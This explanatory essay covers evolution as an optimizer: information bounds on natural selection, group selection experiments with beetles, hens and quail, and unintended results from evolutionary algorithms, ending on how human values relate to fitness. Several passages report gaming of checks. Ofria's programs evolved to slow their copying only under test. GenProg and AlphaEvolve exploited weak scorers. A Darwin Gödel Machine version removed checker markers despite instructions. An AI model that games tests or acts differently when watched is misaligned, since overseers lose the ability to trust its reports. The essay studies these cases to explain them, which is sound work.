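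In general, if the average number of harmful mutations is M, removing the worse half lowers it by about 0.8√M. Now consider a genome with G meaningful bases and an error rate of u per base. It acquires about Gu new errors per generation. If we tolerate some fixed share of wrong bases, M grows in proportion to G, so the number of errors that selection can remove grows with √G. Leaving out constants, the two balance when

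Gu = √G, so G = 1/u²

With an error rate of 10^-8, Yudkowsky's argument allowed 10^8 meaningful bases, while this argument allows something like 10^16, far more than any genome contains. A human genome of 3 billion bases would acquire about 30 errors per generation. Selection could remove them as fast as they arrived once people had about 1,400 harmful mutations each, a tiny fraction of their bases. As a check, the same rule predicts about 35 wrong bits in Wei Dai's run, which had 53. The rule's prediction is a little low because selection uses up some of the variation it works on.

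According to the LessWrong summary, one mutation still causes one death, but one death can remove more than one mutation. This can't be quite right when mutation and selection are in balance, because if each death removes ten mutations, then ten new mutations cause only one death. The better conclusion is that the principle of one death per mutation fails under this kind of selection.

The simulation's assumptions favor selection. Mating is random, every base matters equally, and the least fit half never breed. In nature, many deaths are due to chance, so the gain from each death is smaller. But the simulation was only meant to test a mathematical bound, which a single fair counterexample can refute.

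In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins reached the inverse-square result in a different way. He imagines Alice, a geneticist in prison, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She selects flies for many generations and releases them, and her colleague Bob catches one and reads its genome. The amount she can tell him measures how much information selection can put into a genome. Watkins calculated that this amount can be proportional to 1/u² if the flies reproduce sexually, but is of the order of ln(N)/u if they reproduce asexually, which is much less when errors are rare.

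His analysis also shows that if selection has to keep an entire genome free of errors, the limit is about 0.69/u bases, or 69 million at the mammalian error rate. Yudkowsky's 100 million was therefore a reasonable estimate for a species without sex. The inverse-square rule also requires a population larger than about 1/(4u), or 25 million, which mammals may not have.

Aaronson's test has since also produced evidence against the bound. In 2014 Rands and colleagues estimated that selection is preserving 8.2% of the human genome, which is about 246 million bases, or more than 60 megabytes. Yudkowsky was still right that most human DNA is probably junk, but the limit he calculated isn't the reason.

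### Worden against MacKay

Yudkowsky had taken the limit of about one bit per generation from a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, who was extending work by the geneticist Motoo Kimura. Worden restates the limit and defends it against MacKay in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to that paper. If each pair of parents has n offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation over the long run.

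Worden counts information in the traits of a species, not in its DNA. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, and all their descendants have blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if body weights go from varying by 10 kilograms either side of the average to varying by 5. He argues that the limit holds with or without sex.

In MacKay's 1999 model, each genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. Each generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variety, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, it can gain about √G. For a genome of 10^8 bits, that is as many as 10,000 bits per generation.

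Worden objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting. The objection has some merit, as Wei Dai showed with a puzzle in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Alice has to answer 100 true-or-false questions that she knows nothing about, and Bob can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score is 50.5. But if they agree in advance that the bit will tell her whether most of the answers are true or false, she can give that answer every time and expect to get about 54 right, four more than by guessing.

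The first generation of MacKay's model has the same peculiarity. Starting from 10^8 random bits, selection makes about 4,000 more of them good, but each bit is then good only 50.004% of the time, and by Watkins's measure the whole genome contains half a bit of information. The gains soon build on one another, though, and after 100 generations the total is a few thousand bits, well past Worden's limit. So the objection about definitions applies only to the start of the process.

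Worden's other objection is that fitness isn't a sum of small, independent contributions. Proteins fold in complicated ways, and the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to extract energy, needs every one of its enzymes. Fitness is therefore more like a product, in which a single zero makes the whole product zero. But products don't by themselves undermine MacKay's model, which depends on how individuals rank. Multiplying many factors close to 1 ranks individuals almost exactly as adding small gains and losses would. The model does have difficulty with parts that are useless until other parts are in place, and on those Worden's view agrees with the example of variants A and B.

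To show how slow evolution must be, Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. Practically no animal would have all 40 bits right by chance, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One animal in 16 has the first 4 bits by chance, and that stage takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation. This is a sensible estimate for one organ, but it doesn't cover how many other traits could improve during the same 1,300 generations, which is what Worden and MacKay disagreed about.

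MacKay blamed the difference between their results on Worden's assumption that an individual's genes determine its chance of having children regardless of its competitors. Worden calls this a red herring, though he concedes that his 1995 proof wasn't rigorous. MacKay died in 2016 and could not reply. Other researchers still rely on MacKay's result. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, for example, credits him with showing that recombination speeds up the gain of information.

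### A more general bound

The most thorough treatment is by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define genetic information as the difference that selection makes. Imagine letting the same population evolve many times with selection and many times without it. If selection always produces the same base at n places in the genome, where otherwise any base would be equally likely, it has added 2n bits. If it only makes some bases likelier than others, it has added less. They then prove that

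information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it, also in bits. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. If half a population fails to breed and the rest do equally well, C is exactly 1 bit. The limits that Kimura and Worden proposed amount to C alone, so the new bound is higher by a factor of N.

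A species comes close to this bound only if selection on each gene is weak. Chance alone occasionally spreads a variant through the whole population, and weak selection just improves its odds. Strong selection also makes the variant spread quickly, which requires large differences in fitness but adds nothing to the final result. In the extreme case, where only carriers may breed, a variant takes over in one generation and the population gains one bit per bit of C, compared with up to N bits under weak selection. According to Hledík and colleagues, the earlier limits were too strict because they came from models that left out chance.

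They also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad variant, and gave every good variant a 1% advantage. The share of good variants settled at about two thirds, compared with about half without selection. No single gene was reliably good, and each contributed less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits. The population was 11 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and the variation in fitness needed to keep it there was only 0.0012 bits per generation.

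Hledík and colleagues give a rough example with a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03. The bound then allows up to 600 bits per generation, enough to specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They think selection is unlikely to have achieved this, because some of it was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing environments would have reversed some of the gains. How much information a genome can maintain at a given cost is still an open problem.

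This work refutes Worden's limit as a general law, and Hledík's thesis has an appendix on how random drift violates the limit. The work doesn't show that real species evolve anywhere near the new bound. Yudkowsky had said that nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and Wei Dai replied that helpful mutations may be too rare for that.

### What is left of the claim that evolution is slow

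Natural selection is undoubtedly slow to establish a single new variant. The variant takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread, and the wait beforehand for a mutation that survives its first few generations may be even longer. The case for slowness is strongest for new machinery whose parts depend on one another, because these delays follow one another and can't all overlap, even in a large gene pool.

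A limit in bits also doesn't measure how hard a design is to reach. Yudkowsky mentions that freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, as far as biologists know. Two of them are ATP synthase and the bacterial flagellum, a tiny propeller. Animals have evolved many organs more complicated than a wheel and axle, so a shortage of information probably didn't stop them from evolving wheels. The obstacle may have been that the intermediate stages were useless.

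The claim fails for traits that depend on many genes with small effects, such as height. Selection can shift thousands of existing variants a little at once, and the trait can change a great deal without any of them reaching fixation.

The newer bound undercuts an argument about the human brain. Worden estimated that selection has put at most about 10 million bits of design into animal brains over 100 million generations. Human brains grew during the last 2 million years, less than 1% of that time, so he concluded that they can contain very little new design. But 2 million years is about 80,000 human generations, and at 600 bits per generation, the newer bound would allow 48 million bits. The real figure is probably far lower, but population genetics no longer proves that it was small, so it can't settle whether the jump in human abilities came from a minor change to the brain or from a great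 many changes.

Evolution is slow when measured in generations, but not always in calendar time. A variant with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. That would take people about 19,000 years, while bacteria that divide every half hour would need 16 days.

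## What selection produced when people set it a goal

Population genetics can estimate how fast selection will change a population, but it is less useful for predicting which of several possible solutions the population will evolve. Yudkowsky claims that an optimizer will often reach its target by a route its observers didn't intend or even consider. Biologists, animal breeders and programmers have all given selection a goal, on paper or in practice, so we can compare what they expected with what they got.

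### Predators that were supposed to hold back

The biologists who expected predators to limit their own breeding, most famously the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards in 1962, argued that this was for the good of the group. As Sinervo (1997) describes the reasoning in *Levels of Selection*, a group that strips its food supply dies out, while a group whose members hold back survives, so restraint should become common even though each animal has fewer offspring as a result. According to Tooby (2023) in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, biologists similarly supposed that weaker animals in a pecking order gave up resources to stronger ones because this was good for everyone.

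George Williams and other critics replied that cheats would spread in such a group. If most foxes hold back, a fox that doesn't will raise more cubs, and those cubs will eat the rabbits that the other foxes left. Groups also die out much more slowly than individuals, so selection between groups is usually too slow to undo the effects of selection within them.

This makes group selection difficult but not impossible. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the condition under which a trait that costs its bearer something and helps its neighbours can spread:

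C / B < F_ST

C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the neighbours, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours it helps. A gene that costs its bearer one unit and gives a brother three meets the condition, since C/B is 1/3 and a brother's relatedness is 1/2. Foxes that leave rabbits uneaten mostly help foxes that aren't close relatives, so the cost would have to be tiny compared with the benefit to meet the condition.

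Yudkowsky cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism costs 3% of fitness and purely altruistic groups are twice as fit as purely selfish ones. Migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Under these generous assumptions, altruists survive alongside selfish animals. If the groups are twice as large, or the cost is 6%, the altruists disappear. He adds that observation did more than mathematics to settle the dispute, because predators didn't restrain their breeding and their populations often crashed.

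Selection on individuals can favour delayed breeding, because an animal that waits may raise more surviving young over its lifetime. This could explain why rabbits under stress reabsorb their embryos, which one reader raised as an objection because it looks like restraint. Williams had shown that apparent cases of restraint closely matched what was best for the individual.

Group selection does sometimes matter in the wild. Sinervo describes a gene variant in mice, the t-allele, that gets into 85–95% of a male's sperm instead of half. Males with two copies are sterile. Calculations that ignore groups predict that the variant will make up 70% of copies of the gene, but biologists found only 36%. Mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and when both are sterile the group dies out and its t-alleles are lost. So selection between groups can hold back a gene that spreads within them,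 but here it took very small groups and an effect as severe as sterility.

### Wade's flour beetles

In a 1976 experiment, the American biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in the laboratory, using flour beetles, which sometimes eat the eggs and young of their own species. Each treatment had 48 populations, which began with 16 adults each. After 37 days Wade counted the adults. In one treatment he bred the next round of populations from those with the fewest adults, and in another from those with the most.

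*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds of selection, the lines Wade selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those he selected for small populations averaged 20. The beetles from the small lines were also more cannibalistic. Yudkowsky writes that the adults adapted to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than restrain their breeding and live in peace.

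This account is slightly oversimplified. Flour beetles already practised cannibalism, and selection only changed how much of it there was. A population can also end up with few adults because its members lay fewer eggs or develop slowly, and choosing populations by their number of adults doesn't distinguish between these causes. More cannibalism therefore doesn't prove that the beetles showed no restraint.

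There is good reason to expect cannibalism, because a beetle that eats a larva gets a meal and removes a competitor. Selection within the group therefore favours it too, whereas a beetle that lays fewer eggs gains nothing. When Wade selected for small populations, he was favouring groups for a behaviour that already benefited individuals. The two pressures conflicted in the lines he selected for large populations, and Goldsby and colleagues note that cannibalism was lower there.

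In a discussion titled *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader argued that the beetles vindicate group selection, because the populations did become small and a small population won't exhaust its food, no matter how it stays small. The reader was right about the power of group selection, which produced the result Wade measured, but the early group selectionists were wrong about how populations would stay small.

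### Searching in a different order

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, argues that nobody expected cannibalism because people, unlike natural selection, start with solutions that seem acceptable. Someone who wants to stop foxes from eating all the rabbits finds that smaller litters would work and stops looking. Eating other foxes' cubs would also work, but it is so repugnant that the person never considers it.

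The mistake is therefore hard for the person making it to notice. The group selectionists considered only restraint, so they never compared its likelihood with that of cannibalism. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* suggests that if they had asked neutrally what selection for small populations would produce, they would have thought of cannibalism long before restraint.

Some readers weren't convinced. One pointed out that human groups short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours instead of having fewer children, and accused Yudkowsky of being too optimistic about people. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said no human could think of the ugly solution, only that it hadn't occurred to the group selectionists. This makes his claim more modest, because it now depends on who is predicting. An entomologist who had watched flour beetles eat their young might well have guessed right.

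Another reader suspected Yudkowsky of predicting the theory's downfall after the fact. Yudkowsky calls Wade's result massively obvious in retrospect, but this calls for caution, since almost any result can seem obvious once you know it. One famous surprise isn't enough to tell us how often people mispredict selection. But the advice to list the ugly solutions first takes little effort to follow and doesn't depend on how common such surprises are.

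A reader also asked how anyone could overcome the bias if every person and group has it. Yudkowsky answered that bridges stay up, and that engineers don't rely on plausible arguments that they will. He wanted AI designers to have mathematics that made predictions as precise as the engineers' predictions.

### Muir's hens

Animal breeders often get the results they select for. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, notes that the milk yield of American cows doubled between 1905 and 1965 and has doubled again since. Breeders had similar success with hens by breeding from the best layers, but the hens pecked one another so badly that farmers had to trim their beaks or house them separately. A hen may lay more than her cagemates because she has a better metabolism or because she bullies them away from the food, so selecting the best layers can also select for aggression.

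The American geneticist William Muir tried selecting whole cages instead, and reported the results in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996). He began with White Leghorn hens in 1982. He housed the daughters of each cockerel together, with untrimmed beaks, and selected or rejected each family as a group. Annual deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year, and their total weight from 5.1 to 13.4 kilograms. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation.

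The hens laid more eggs mainly because they lived longer. Their laying rate also rose, from 52 eggs per 100 days alive to 68. At the old rate, 348 days of life would have given about 181 eggs, so longer survival accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 extra eggs and faster laying for the rest.

Henhouse conditions also affect how many birds die, so comparing generations isn't enough to show that breeding made the difference. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared three stocks side by side in cages of 12: Muir's selected hens, unselected hens from the same original stock, and a commercial strain. In the figures Yudkowsky quotes for three such stocks, 20% of the selected hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the commercial ones.

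The commercial hens, which people usually cite as evidence that breeding from the best individuals makes hens vicious, did very badly in these cages. But the comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to individual selection, because the commercial hens had different ancestors from the others and companies had bred them for a market in which farmers trimmed beaks.

Muir later tested the two methods more directly in quail, in an experiment described in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014). He kept the quail in groups of 16 and tried to breed heavier birds. In one line he chose parents by the estimated effect of their genes on their own weight. In the other he also counted the effect on their companions' weight. After six generations, the birds in the second line were significantly heavier and slightly fewer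 of them died. In the first line, weight had if anything gone down, and deaths had increased.

Ellen and colleagues explain this with a sum. If an animal lives in a group of n, its genes' total effect on the group is

total effect = effect on itself + (n − 1) × effect on each companion

Suppose a hen's genes make her lay 10 extra eggs but make each of the 8 other hens in her cage lay 2 fewer. The cage then produces 6 fewer eggs in total. A breeder who counts only each hen's own eggs will breed from her, and if many of the best layers are like this, the next generation will lay fewer eggs.

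Individual selection backfires when companions are unrelated and genes that help their bearer do enough harm to others. For one population of crossbred hens, Ellen and colleagues predict that each round of individual selection for longer survival would shorten life by 8.1 days, while selecting groups would lengthen it by 10.5. For purebred hens, however, the two methods would do about equally well, adding 9.7 and 9.6 days, because the genes that help a purebred hen survive don't tend to hurt her cagemates. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that breeders of cows, apples and wheat mostly ignore such social effects and still get higher yields every year.

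The makeup of the groups also matters. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (2013), Muir, Bijma and Schinckel found that quail in family groups gained about ten times as much weight per round of selection as quail in random groups, and fewer of them died (6.6% compared with 8.5%). Muir's hens also lived in families, so choosing a good cage meant choosing relatives with similar genes.

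Breeding for survival on real farms has had less dramatic results. In a programme within an ordinary breeding company, hens from the high-survival line outlived unselected hens by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. The company had to mate its hens before it knew much about survival, which kept selection weak.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

One of the two lessons Yudkowsky draws from the hens is that selection acts on whatever people select, which may not be what they care about. He borrows a comparison with the energy company Enron, which each year fired the 10% of employees with the worst performance ratings and gave the top performers huge rewards. Traders could improve their figures by cheating or undermining colleagues, and the company collapsed in 2001.

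A reader objected that Enron had simply set bad incentives, and asked what evolution had to do with it. The objection is fair because employees who change their behaviour to keep their jobs aren't evolving, and neither were Vaid's agents when they copied a cheat. Firing people does select against some kinds of employee, but the comparison works mainly because incentives and selection can go wrong in the same way.

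Another reader summed up the lesson as getting exactly what you specify in your fitness function, the score by which you select. Someone pointed out in reply that the hen breeders didn't get even that, because they selected for eggs and got fewer than they could have. Muir also selected for eggs, but he scored whole cages instead of individual hens. So a sensible score can fail if people apply it to the wrong unit, and correcting the unit can make selection work very well.

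Yudkowsky's other lesson is that people who see a butterfly and decide to use evolution themselves forget how long butterflies took to evolve. Ten generations of breeding aren't remotely comparable to 3.85 billion years. An evolutionary biologist among his readers thought this exaggerated how slow evolution is. Life took most of its history to become multicellular, but perhaps only because selection for it was weak, and simple multicellular forms have evolved quickly in the laboratory under strong selection. Muir's hens partly support the biologist, since selection greatly improved their survival within three generations, though it used variation already in the flock and didn't produce new organs.

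### Circuits and programs

Evolutionary algorithms are computer programs that use selection to improve a design. They make many copies with random changes, score each copy, and breed from the best. In 2007 Yudkowsky thought they could sometimes compete with human designers on a design with 57 elements but failed on anything much larger, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast. He added that they rarely beat other search methods on the same problem.

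A famous small example is the circuit that the British researcher Adrian Thompson described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He evolved it in a block of 100 cells on a chip whose connections a computer can rearrange, and he provided no clock. The task is difficult without a clock because each cell reacts within billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. He began with 50 random configurations and scored each one by running it on the real chip.

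After a few thousand generations, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly. Fewer than 40 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They were presumably influencing their neighbours through a physical side effect, such as the shared power supply. The circuit worked well only within a temperature range spanning about 10°C, and it performed less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

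Thompson's circuits did the task he scored them on. He had deliberately left out the usual design rules to find out whether evolution could use properties of the chip that engineers avoid. But he hadn't scored the circuits on working at other temperatures or on other chips, so selection didn't favour the ones that would. A human engineer would have met those requirements without being told.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects dozens of stories like this from other researchers. In one, GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a program that sorted lists. The test was whether the items in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no items to be out of order. In another case, the score measured how closely a program's output matched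 a file of correct answers. One evolved version deleted the file and output nothing, so the comparison found no differences and gave it a perfect score.

The story most obviously relevant to AI safety comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose again. Ofria found that his test always used the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

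Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal environment. Some programs then performed the actions that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. None of these programs understood that he was testing them. Behavior that functions as deception can therefore evolve without any intention to deceive, provided that variants behave differently under test and their survival depends on the result.

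Unintended results aren't always bad. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved many gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could choose a suitable one after an injury. They classified the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot couldn't walk with no feet touching the ground. But in one evolved gait, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a success, because the researchers wanted a wide range of gaits.

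Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, so their collection isn't evidence of how often evolved solutions are surprising. The surprises in it have ordinary causes. The designer left out a requirement that seemed too obvious to state, or used a measurement that a program could satisfy without doing the job. Both causes would be present with any powerful search, whether or not it resembled evolution.

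### When a language model proposes the changes

Evolutionary algorithms have since exceeded Yudkowsky's limit of a few dozen elements. By 2017, researchers at Uber had used a simple one to set more than four million adjustable numbers in neural networks that played Atari games. Researchers made a bigger change when they replaced random mutation with a language model.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in May 2025, evolves computer programs. A user supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. AlphaEvolve shows some of the best programs found so far to a language model, which suggests changes to the code. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the new program and adds it to its collection if it is good enough. The cycle repeats, and AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of approaches in the collection so that the search doesn't get stuck on one.

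AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, which nobody had improved on for this general case in 56 years. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

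These results refute the forecast about size but support part of the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky thought blind search would fail because there are too many combinations to try. A language model trained on a vast amount of human code doesn't search blindly, since most of its suggestions are at least sensible. Selection still contributed, because results got worse when Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolutionary part, so that the model kept starting from the original program. Results also got worse when the team used only a smaller language model.

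Having a language model propose solutions helps, because it learned from what people write and its proposals may be closer to what people have in mind, but it doesn't remove the problem of loopholes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They had to write the scoring programs carefully, because the system would exploit rounding errors, or conditions that the scorer checked only at certain points. They made the scoring stricter to prevent this, much as Ofria had repaired his test.

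The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same month as AlphaEvolve, applies the method to an AI agent that writes software. The agent proposes changes to its own code. The system discards versions that can no longer edit code and tests the rest on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agent solved on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

The researchers also tried using the system to fix a fault in the agent, which sometimes claimed to have run tests it hadn't run. They scored versions with a checker that looked for special markers in the agent's log. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the checker nothing to detect, although it had been instructed not to tamper with them. Zhang and colleagues could see this because the system stores every version's code and ancestry. Thompson had no similar record to explain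 his circuit, only the wiring and a working tone detector.

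## Why humans do not pursue what selection rewarded

Humans are also a product of selection, and unlike flour beetles, they can tell us what they want. Few want to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Yudkowsky explained why in two posts published in November 2007. The posts are about the kind of mind selection built, so they are more relevant to comparing an AI with an organism than to comparing an AI with selection itself.

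### Taste buds and ice cream

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them got more of the calories they needed. In rich countries calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, but our taste buds haven't changed. We like ice cream very much, and a scoop has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find.

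Yudkowsky writes that nobody deliberately maximizing their inclusive genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This measure of fitness includes effects on relatives who carry the same gene variants. He exaggerates, since sharing a cookie might win someone an ally or a mate, but people rarely eat cookies for that reason.

He thinks we go wrong by confusing a thing with the purpose behind it. The designer of a Phillips screwdriver had a particular screw in mind, but the screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. A taste bud is a molecular sensor attached to circuitry that makes a person want more of the same food. It exists because, over thousands of generations, people who liked sugar had more surviving children. Today it can lead someone to eat chocolate, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children.

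The last part of that chain is a guess, but the argument holds without it. The anthropologist Donald Symons had made the same point about sugar much earlier. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he explains that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, so the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone reproduce now.

Symons's more extreme example is the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day for a supply that lasted 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer Efe men were less likely to find wives. Smoking therefore probably leaves these men with fewer descendants, although the figures don't show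 this directly. Selection could not have prevented this, because the drugs weren't there when human brains evolved.

### An argument among Darwinians

Yudkowsky took his title from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. He opens the post with a line from their essay *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, in which they recommend thinking of organisms as "adaptation-executers" instead of "fitness-maximizers".

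In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) were arguing with other Darwinians. They quote Robin Dunbar, who had suggested that the great variety of social behaviour within a species could follow from a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity. They also quote Austin Hughes, who considered past advantages a very weak explanation for present behaviour.

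Tooby and Cosmides reply that present conditions could not have influenced how selection shaped our ancestors. If people behave adaptively today, it is because their surroundings still resemble the past in the relevant ways. Tooby and Cosmides blame the opposite view partly on the language of purpose. Biologists speak loosely of evolution's "goal", which makes it easy to assume that the organism has the same goal.

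The two sides were closer than this suggests. Alexander (1979), whom Tooby and Cosmides count among their opponents, equated people's interests with reproductive success, but allowed that in a new and fast-changing environment they might pursue "surrogates" for it. With that allowance, his view can also explain why people like ice cream.

Researchers still disagreed about whether counting people's children today is a good way to study their adaptations. Symons thought it usually isn't, and used fever as an example. If fever evolved to fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still have the fewest offspring, because they are the sickest. For similar reasons, we can't infer what people evolved to want just from a high or low birth rate today.

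### Why selection didn't install the goal itself

*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007), published two days after the post on taste buds, asks why selection didn't produce creatures that care only about inclusive genetic fitness, since genes spread only by raising it. Such creatures would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she consumed more than she contributed, and would then kill herself.

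Yudkowsky thinks an animal that valued reproduction could in principle do without appetite or innate curiosity. It would still eat if it knew that starving would prevent it from reproducing, which answers the objection people sometimes raise that an animal with no appetite would starve. Likewise, it would explore if it knew that exploring tends to be useful.

According to Yudkowsky, one obstacle was that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century, and the concept is subtle. It depends on shared variation within your own species rather than the total number of genes you share, since you share about 95% of them with a chimpanzee. Biologists have also only recently understood many of the things that affect reproductive success, such as trading favours with people who aren't relatives. Anyone who had tried to maximize their fitness without this knowledge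 would have done it badly.

The other obstacle was that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. An animal that eats sugary fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. Its brain couldn't follow that chain, but its genes could build a brain that liked the taste of apples, and the animal then only had to learn how to get them. Selection accumulated many such rewards, for eating, nest-building, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex. Each had been correlated with reproduction in the past, and each came soon enough after the behaviour for the animal to learn from it.

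When our ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get what their brains already found rewarding. That took a fairly small change to the brain, whereas replacing all the rewards with a single goal would have meant rebuilding the system, which selection can't do in one step. In Yudkowsky's phrase, selection's one criterion had splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". People went on wanting sex for its own sake, and when they invented contraception, they had no innate drive to see the loss of fitness as a reason against it.

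This history is plausible, but it is a reconstruction that nobody can check by observing the first planners. The "thousand" is not a literal count. Genes might specify a great many separate desires, or a few rewards from which people learn the rest, and the post is compatible with both. Its readers have since complained that a theory with hundreds of small innate values can fit almost any behaviour. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the number, because in either case the brain contains stand-ins for fitness rather than fitness itself.

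### What the posts were for

Neither post makes a prediction about AI. *Thou Art Godshatter* comes closest when it says that selection's criterion "did not successfully quine". A quine is a program that prints its own code, so Yudkowsky means that selection did not copy its criterion into the minds it produced. He also calls brains "protein computers", so readers can easily take the remark as a warning to anyone who builds a mind.

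Yudkowsky says humans did not inherit reproductive fitness as a goal mainly because evolution is stupid, and also because early brains could handle only short-term desires. He imagines a human engineer noticing that the new ability to plan had made the old rewards unnecessary, and replacing them with an explicit goal. If evolution's stupidity were the whole problem, competent designers would have less to worry about. He also suggests that selection might produce true fitness-maximizers given another billion years.

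The screwdriver example applies more widely than natural selection, because a screwdriver has an intelligent designer and still doesn't share the designer's purpose. But a screwdriver has no goals of its own, so we can't infer from it which goals an AI would have.

In the 2000s Yudkowsky used the posts mainly to explain why human values are so complicated. Some people told him they had found the one simple principle that a superintelligent AI would need. He answered them in *Fake Utility Functions* (December 2007), which refers back to the argument about taste buds. If our values are left over from many separate selection pressures, a short formula is unlikely to contain them all. *Value is Fragile* (January 2009) adds that leaving out just one value could be disastrous. An AI that had every human value except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single good experience, repeated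 endlessly.

The same account explains why another optimizer wouldn't end up with our values. They come from a particular history, in which our ancestors had to find scarce calories, raise slow-growing children and keep allies. An AI without that history would lack a love of music or a sense of fairness unless someone supplied them. Programmers of the hand-designed AI that Yudkowsky had in mind would therefore have to specify human values in full or find a way for the AI to learn them. Later writers often used the argument to make a stronger claim, that an AI trained towards one goal will end up with a different one. That claim depends on how closely training resembles selection.

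### Whether fitness is a target at all

The argument assumes that selection optimized humans for fitness. In 2023 Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, rejected this assumption in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argued that selection favours particular traits in particular places, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them.

One of his examples is the peppered moth. Most of these moths in England were light until factory smoke blackened some cities, which made dark moths there harder for birds to see. Dark moths became common, and when the air cleared, light ones took over again. Selection favoured opposite colours at different times, though we could say that it favoured fitter moths throughout.

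Sotala then imagines breeding moths himself because he likes light ones. Suppose a single gene has a light variant and a dark variant. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds from all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. The light variant rises from 60% of all copies to 67.5%, and its fitness is 38% higher than the dark variant's. He chose the moths for their colour, not their fitness, and the fitness figure just measures how strongly he favoured light ones. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the choosing.

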